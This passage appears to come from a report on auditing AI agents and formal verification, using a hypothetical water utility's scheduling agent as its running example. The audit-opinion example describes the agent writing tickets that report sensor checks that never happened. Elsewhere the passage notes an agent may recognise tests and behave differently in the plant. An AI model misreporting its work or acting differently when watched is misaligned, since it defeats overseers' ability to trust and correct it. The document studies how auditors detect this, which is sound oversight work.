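A computer-checked proof does something similar for mathematics. The author writes the proof in a language such as Lean, in which every step has to follow from earlier steps by fixed rules of logic. A small program called the kernel checks only whether each step follows these rules, so it can check an argument that no person could follow.

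On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean version.

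OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because of a sign error. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the error invalidated a central argument and a construction that two related papers used. OpenAI also revised 14 others. thezvi notes that the three withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs. A person can easily overlook a plus sign that should be a minus, but Lean's kernel would reject a step that depended on it.

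Size is much less of an obstacle for a computer than for a person. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. A person reading one line a second would need more than two working years to finish it.

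A day later, the organisation that develops Lean and a group that maintains its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes two precautions that auditors could also use. The groups used several independent checkers, some written in different programming languages, and two of the checkers had been proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. They also checked an inert copy, in case the original files contained malicious code. Lean has had bugs, but a bug in one checker is unlikely to appear in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

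A checked result may still teach people very little. OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns equations for fluid flow, came with a 166-page manuscript. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the solution was correct but had so far learned little from it. This is a serious loss for mathematicians, but it may matter less to a utility, which mainly needs to know that its gateway obeys a rule. However, engineers who don't understand the proof may be unable to adapt it when they install a forty-first pump, and would then need a new proof.

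### Whether the proof is about the right thing

The kernel confirms that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the theorem states what people meant to prove. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about Yang-Mills theory, the equations physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Five outside physicists compared the Lean version, about a million lines long, with the problem and accepted it. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they said "we do not claim to fully understand" the accompanying 1,147-page explanation.

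In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematician Peter Woit argues that OpenAI proved a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem excludes unless the solver also proves further properties. He does not object to the logic, so the proof can be correct and still not settle the question that OpenAI's announcement seemed to answer. People have to resolve such a dispute by closely reading the statement and the original problem, and running the checker again would not help.

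A checked proof may also differ from the explanation that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot an argument that wrongly factored x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the original expression equals 1 and the factored version equals −1. When they asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

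They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier-Stokes work, where the Lean version sometimes proves a weaker estimate than the manuscript states, but they do not dispute the theorem. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

The utility could make the same mistake. Its manual might state that the gateway rejects any schedule that would take a reservoir below two metres, when the proof guarantees this only below 1.8 metres. Or the proof might apply to last year's version of the program. The auditor therefore has to read exactly what was proved, compare it with the audit criterion, and confirm that the program that was proved is the one in use.

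### Access rules and protocol code

Formal verification, which applies such proofs to engineered systems, is already used outside mathematics. In *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, Mehta mentions chip designs and French software that calculates family benefits. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes a general-purpose AI that converted zlib, a data compression library, into Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. Such a proof is possible because people can state exactly what the program should do, for example that unpacking a compressed file must return the original.

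Access rules often allow an equally exact statement. Suppose an AI redesigns the utility's permissions and produces 20,000 lines of settings. The auditor wants to know that the scheduling agent cannot reprogram a pump controller, even through other programs. Along with the settings, the AI supplies a list of everything the agent can influence. In terms of the earlier permission graph, a simple program then checks three facts:

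- The agent is on the list.
- The power to reprogram a controller is not on the list.
- No arrow leads from anything on the list to anything outside it.

If all three are true, every path that starts at the agent stays on the list, so none can reach that power. The auditor does not need to understand the 20,000 lines or trust the AI that wrote them. But the check covers only the arrows in the graph, so if nobody recorded that the maintenance agent acts on tickets, the list could pass all three tests even though the path exists.

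Auditors can check a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages, in a similar way. Suppose the agent and a repair crew must never control the same pump at once. The utility creates one digital token for each pump, and only the token's holder may send the pump commands. To hand over control, the holder gives up the token and sends it in a message, and the receiver takes it out of the message. Neither step adds a token, so a pump that starts with one can never have two, however many times the agent and the crew exchange it.

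The proof would fail if the network could deliver the same message twice, because the receiver might then create a second token. The designers would have to number the messages and make the receiver ignore repeated numbers. Ordinary tests might miss this fault for years if duplicates are rare. A proof has to cover duplicates unless its assumptions rule them out, so the auditor should read the assumptions as carefully as the conclusion.

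### Plans with no exact statement of safety

Suppose the agent proposes a plan to replace 12 of the utility's 40 pumps over the summer, and the auditor asks whether the plan is safe. No checker can verify this until somebody defines "safe". The engineers might require that pressure never fall below a set level in any district. They would then have to choose the highest demand to allow for, how many pumps may fail at once, and whether a hospital needs a higher minimum than an office.

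They could write 30 such conditions, and a computer could prove that the plan meets all of them according to a model of the pipes. The plan might still endanger people in a way that nobody listed, for instance by leaving one exhausted crew responsible for every urgent repair in August. Like the earlier proof about the gateway, this one would hold only if its description of the plant is accurate.

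An AI could help write the conditions, but someone would still have to judge whether they capture what the utility means. Bastounis and colleagues argue that translating mathematical text faithfully into a formal language is, in general, even harder than Turing's problem of deciding whether a given calculation will ever finish. Words like "safe" and "enough" are usually vaguer than a mathematician's. People can still agree on a particular condition, but this means that no automatic method can be relied on to translate every request correctly.

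The auditor can still divide the plan into parts that need different kinds of review. A computer can check the precisely defined conditions, and engineers can test predicted water levels against past records. Simple equipment can enforce limits that contain some mistakes. Models can generate arguments about the remaining questions, such as whether the crews will cope, but people who know the plant have to answer them.

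If the reviewers still can't judge an important part, the utility can ask for a simpler plan. It might replace one pump at a time, keep each old pump until the new one has run for two weeks, and stop if the pressure drops. This could take two summers and cost more. But the engineers could follow each step and undo most of them, so they would not have to trust the AI about the whole plan.

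## Writing the audit opinion and keeping it valid

After the tests, the auditor has a long list of findings, and the utility's board wants to know whether it can rely on the system. The auditor grades each finding by impact and likelihood, works out how much of the system the serious ones affect, and writes an opinion no stronger than the evidence supports.

### From findings to an opinion

Some auditors multiply impact by likelihood to get a single score, but this can hide the difference between frequent small losses and rare large ones. Suppose the agent opens 1,000 unnecessary maintenance tickets a year at $50 each, and there is a 1% chance each year of a burst main that would cost $5 million. Both have an expected cost of $50,000 a year, but only the burst main could flood a street. The auditor should therefore report impact and likelihood separately. If an attacker could cause the fault,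 the auditor should judge its likelihood by how hard the attack would be, not how often it has happened, because an attacker can deliberately arrange an unusual combination of events.

Security auditors can borrow the detailed rules that financial auditors use to turn findings into an opinion. Under *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), from the Irish audit regulator IAASA, the type of opinion depends on whether a serious problem is confined to part of the accounts or is "pervasive". The table adapts this to an AI system.

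| What the auditor found | Confined to part of the system | Pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The system fails a criterion | Qualified opinion: the system meets the criteria "except for" this problem | Adverse opinion: the system does not meet the criteria |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion: "except for the possible effects" of what is missing | Disclaimer: the auditor gives no opinion |

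Suppose supervisors approve 7 of 30 harmful requests that the auditor planted. This would justify a qualified opinion, because the gateway and the safe operating limits still work when a supervisor makes a mistake. The path through the patch server would justify an adverse opinion, because it let the agent reprogram the controllers and so made every limit that depended on them unreliable.

If the utility refuses to show the gateway's settings, the auditor asks it to reconsider, then goes to the board and looks for other evidence. If that fails and the missing evidence could affect the whole opinion, IAASA requires the auditor to withdraw where the law allows, and otherwise to issue a disclaimer, which states that the auditor can't give an opinion. This is milder than the adverse inference that Brundage and colleagues recommend, because an accountant needs evidence of actual errors to give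 an adverse opinion. An insurer should probably still treat a disclaimer as a bad sign.

An auditor who gives an adverse opinion or a disclaimer may not add a clean opinion on one part of the same accounts. The same rule would stop the utility from advertising that its logs had passed when it had failed the audit as a whole.

Accountants may also disclaim an opinion, in extremely rare cases, when they have enough evidence about each uncertainty but can't tell how the uncertainties interact. This may be less rare with AI agents. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of harmful requests and supervisors approve 25% of those they see. If the two fail independently, 1.25% of harmful requests get through. If supervisors approve every harmful request the monitor misses, 5% get through. An auditor with good evidence about the monitor and the supervisors separately still can't tell which figure is right.

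### Limited and reasonable assurance

An opinion also has to show how thorough the work was. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, the international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial accounts, reproduced by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants (2022), distinguishes two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and states the conclusion positively: "In our opinion, the gateway rejected every schedule above a pump's rated speed." For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and states the conclusion negatively: "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the gateway accepted such a schedule."

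The negative sentence could be true even if the auditor hardly looked. A limited assurance report therefore has to describe the work and state that the assurance is substantially lower. (The lowest of the AI Assurance Levels for developers is also called limited assurance.)

The European Union requires reasonable assurance in its audits of very large online platforms. Brown cites this as proof that accountants' methods can work for algorithms. Audit firms coped well with questions about procedures, such as whether a platform had assessed its risks, but they struggled to judge how the algorithms behaved because there were few criteria and each firm had to write its own. The utility's auditor is in a similar position and could give reasonable assurance on the gateway but only limited assurance on the agent's decisions. The report would then have to state the two conclusions separately.

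### An assurance case for the overflow claim

An assurance case, which developers often call a safety case, is a structured argument that leads from evidence to a claim and states its assumptions. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes how a reviewer checks such an argument for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. The Forum's members are the companies under review, but a sceptical reviewer can use the same method.

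Suppose the utility claims that its agent cannot make the tank from the earlier example overflow. The tank overflows at 5.0 metres, and the utility has set the system to switch to the simple controller at 4.7 metres. The claim depends on four steps.

| Step | Evidence | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| The water rises by at most 0.02 metres a minute | Pump ratings, the tank's area and a test at full speed | A new pump or another source of water |
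| The switch acts before the true level passes 4.75 metres | 30,000 tests on a rig without a failure; a check of the sensor, which was within 0.05 metres | A stuck sensor or a worn switch |
| The simple controller stops the inflow within 10 minutes | Timed drills | A slow valve or a power cut |
| The agent cannot alter the switch, the controller or the sensor | A search of the permission graph and failed attempts from the agent's account | A new permission or connection |

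If all four steps hold, the highest possible level is

4.7 + 0.05 + (0.02 × 10) = 4.95 metres

which is five centimetres below the rim.

The reviewer then looks for flaws in each step. Even after 30,000 tests without a failure, the switch could still fail about once in 10,000 demands, so "cannot" is too strong. The permission graph may omit a permission. The reviewer should also check what the claim leaves out. The claim would still hold if the agent let the tank run dry, so the utility needs a separate case for low water.

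No step in the argument depends on how the model makes decisions, so the argument would still hold if the model changed, but a single new network connection could invalidate it.

### Two opinions on the same evidence

Both of these opinions are invented, and both auditors saw the same evidence. The first auditor claims too much:

> We have audited the utility's AI pumping system and certify that it is safe and secure. The agent cannot cause an overflow. It made no harmful decision in 3,000 tests, and a supervisor approves every dangerous action. We confirmed from its records that it checks the sensors before it closes maintenance tickets. The developer's auditors found no problems with the model. The system follows industry best practice.

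The other auditor writes a qualified opinion that the evidence supports:

> We audited the controls on the utility's scheduling agent from 1 July to 30 September 2026, against the 22 criteria in the appendix. In our opinion, the controls met these criteria, except those for human approval and the accuracy of maintenance tickets. Supervisors approved 7 of 30 harmful requests that we planted. The agent writes its own tickets, and 3 of the 60 we checked against the historian reported a sensor check that never happened. The agent should not be able to make the tank overflow unless an assumption listed in the appendix is wrong or the switch fails, which our tests suggest happens less than once in 10,000 demands. We give only limited assurance on the agent's decisions. Nothing in 3,000 simulations led us to believe that it submits harmful schedules. This conclusion assumes that the model behaves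 in the plant as it does in tests, which we could not establish. Our conclusion about overflow does not depend on that assumption. We did not examine the model's weights or training, the developer's security, or operation above 35 degrees. This opinion covers model version 4.1 and the permissions and equipment in the appendix. It lapses on 30 September 2027, or earlier if one of the listed changes occurs.

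The careful auditor replaces "safe and secure" with 22 criteria and the period covered, so that readers can see what the system passed and when. The period starts in July because the utility didn't cut the patch server's link to the controllers until June, and an opinion that covered the spring would have had to be adverse.

Both auditors report the 3,000 tests, but that result is consistent with ten harmful schedules a day, and it is even weaker evidence if the agent recognised the tests. The careful auditor therefore gives limited assurance on the agent's decisions and tells the reader which conclusion would still hold if the agent behaved differently in the plant than in the tests.

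The overconfident auditor counts a supervisor's approval as protection without checking whether supervisors notice harmful requests, and accepts the agent's own tickets as proof that it did its work. The careful auditor compares a sample of those tickets with the historian's records, which the agent cannot change.

The sentence about the developer's auditors may be true, but it leaves out which version they tested and how thoroughly. The careful auditor had no access to the model and lists it as not examined. "Best practice" has no agreed meaning here.

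### How an opinion goes out of date

Under the international standard, financial auditors have no duty to keep testing after the date of the report, though they must respond if they learn of facts that might have changed it. This suits accounts for a year that has ended, but Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on and to lose its status when an important one changes.

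The steps in the assurance case already suggest some of those conditions. The table proposes triggers for the utility.

| Change | What the auditor repeats |
|---|---|
| The developer replaces the model or changes its filters, or the utility rewrites the agent's instructions | The simulations and the attack tests |
| The agent gets a new tool, permission or connection | The search of the permission graph, and tests of any new path |
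| Engineers add a pump or a water main | The overflow calculation and the filling test |
| Demand, weather or sensor data move outside the tested range | Simulations with the new data |
| Researchers publish an attack that works on similar agents | That attack, on a test copy |
| The utility or the developer has a serious incident | Whatever the incident calls into question |

The third trigger has nothing to do with AI, so the utility could easily miss it. If a new pump raises the maximum inflow from 20 to 30 cubic metres a minute, the water can rise by 0.3 metres during the takeover. The highest possible level becomes 5.05 metres, and the tank can overflow even though the agent and the switch are unchanged.

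Too many triggers for a new review would also cause problems. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change should require one, and they warn auditors not to overreact. Many of the tests can be repeated quickly, however. At two seconds per decision, the agent can work through 3,000 simulated situations in 100 minutes, so the utility can run them after every update and call the auditor only if the results get worse.

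Product certification can also give customers a reason to leave known vulnerabilities unfixed. *sec-certs* (2023), a study of security certificates for products such as smart cards, notes that a certificate holds only for a fixed configuration, and that researchers have found critical vulnerabilities in products certified at high levels. A customer who installs the fix may then be running an uncertified version. The utility's audit opinion should therefore let it install urgent security updates at once and have the auditor review them afterwards.

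### Annual and continuous auditing

In continuous auditing, an independent auditor runs automated checks throughout the year and can suspend the opinion. It differs from the operator's own monitoring because the auditor chooses the checks and signs the result.

The main advantage of automated daily checks is speed. If a fault is equally likely to appear on any day, an annual audit will find it after six months on average, by which time the utility's agent will have taken about 1.8 million actions. A daily check will find it after half a day on average, or about 5,000 actions. But automated checks cover only what software can measure, such as whether permissions have changed since yesterday. They can't test whether the night crew still knows how to run a pump by hand.

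Reviewing automated results for half an hour every day would take about 23 working days a year on top of, say, a 60-day annual audit, and building the checks would cost extra. Utilities could afford this if several of them shared the tools, but a small one might have to shorten its annual audit to pay for it.

Continuous auditing can also make an auditor less independent. Someone who talks to the same engineers every day may come to see problems as they do, and may be reluctant to risk losing a permanent contract. Staff may also start to rely on the auditor's alerts, which means the auditor is partly judging its own work. To limit this, the utility should keep its own monitoring, and the auditor should report dangerous changes at once but never repair them. Annual audits have a different weakness, because the utility knows when they are due and can tidy up beforehand.

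Brundage and colleagues recommend deep reviews of management and safety culture once or twice a year, extra reviews after major changes, and automated checks of the parts that change fastest. For the utility, that could mean a yearly drill and staff interviews, an extra review after any of the triggers above, and a daily comparison of permissions and model versions.

### Reading someone else's report

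Most people who rely on an audit had no part in it. Before the utility accepts a report from its AI supplier, or an insurer accepts one from the utility, they should ask:

- Which version and settings did the auditor test, and are they still in use?
- Who chose the criteria, and did they do so before seeing any results?
- Is the assurance limited or reasonable, and how long did the work take?
- What did the auditor not examine, and did the company refuse access to anything?
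- Which evidence came from the AI or its operator, and what did the auditor compare it with?
- How many test runs were there, including those before the final clean series?
- How many planted faults did the auditor's methods find, and how many did they miss?
- Which conclusions would fail if the model behaved differently outside tests?
- Do suspiciously many readings fall just inside a limit? Duflo and colleagues found this pattern in the Indian pollution audits.
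- Who paid the auditor, and who could change the text?
- When does the opinion lapse, and who will tell its readers?

Equifax, an American credit bureau, shows what can happen when people skip such questions. Danylak, Lins and Sunyaev (2025), in *The Role of Employees’ Threat Appraisal in Security Certification Compliance*, report that the company held an ISO/IEC 27001 security certificate when intruders stole data on more than 147 million people in 2017. The standard requires organisations to deal with known vulnerabilities, but employees had failed to fix one. Subsidiaries had relied on the certificate instead of doing their own proper security reviews.

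### Whether audits change behaviour

One failure doesn't show that certification is useless. Some of the most favourable figures come from Cyber Essentials, a British scheme that certifies organisations for a year if they have five basic kinds of protection, such as firewalls and prompt security updates. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), written for the UK government, cites 2022 insurance data in which certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than others with the same policy. The UK government later put the difference at 92%, a figure that the National Cyber Security Centre says came from the company that provides the free insurance bundled with the certificate.

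These comparisons may exaggerate the effect, because careful organisations are more likely to get certified. For example, if 10 in 1,000 uncertified organisations make a claim and only 2 in 1,000 certified ones do, the certified group makes 80% fewer claims. But if only 4 in 1,000 of the certified group would have claimed without certification, the certificate prevented half of the group's claims, not 80%. The Record reports that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held a certificate, so those that did could easily be unusual.

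Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current and former holders of Cyber Essentials certificates, who thought they would very likely have adopted the same protections without the scheme. It also surveyed 516 organisations that had never held a certificate and found them about as confident in their security, which suggests that confidence is a poor guide to actual security. Other certificates do not guarantee basic protections. Of 53 organisations with ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials technical requirements.

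Supporters of certification can reply that not everyone volunteered, since the most common main reason for getting certified, given by 35% of holders, was that government contracts required it. Some holders also said the process had revealed weaknesses they did not know about. An earlier technical study, which Pye Tait Consulting cites, found that the scheme's protections dealt with 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities it examined, and that none were dealt with when the protections were absent. The study is good evidence that the protections work, but not that certified organisations keep them in place all year.

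Selecting workplaces at random avoids the bias that arises when careful ones volunteer for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared randomly inspected American workplaces with similar uninspected ones. Injury rates fell by 9.4% after an inspection (the plausible range was 2% to 18%) and injury costs fell by 26%. Inspections can therefore change behaviour, but the government conducting these ones could impose penalties, which a private auditor cannot do.

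The reasons managers give their staff for following the rules may matter too. Danylak and colleagues asked 437 people to imagine working for a certified company. Those who saw a greater threat to security felt more fear and were more willing to follow the certificate's rules, whereas a perceived threat of losing customers made people less willing. The experiment measured intentions in an imaginary job, but it suggests that the utility should talk to its staff about burst mains rather than satisfying its insurer.

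None of these studies covers AI agents. An insurer with 200 utilities as customers could help fill the gap by auditing 100 of them, chosen at random, in the first year and the rest in the second. Serious incidents would be too rare to compare, since even a fall from ten to five could be chance. The insurer could instead measure things at every utility, such as how many permissions its agents have but don't need, or how many minutes it takes to stop an agent in a surprise drill.
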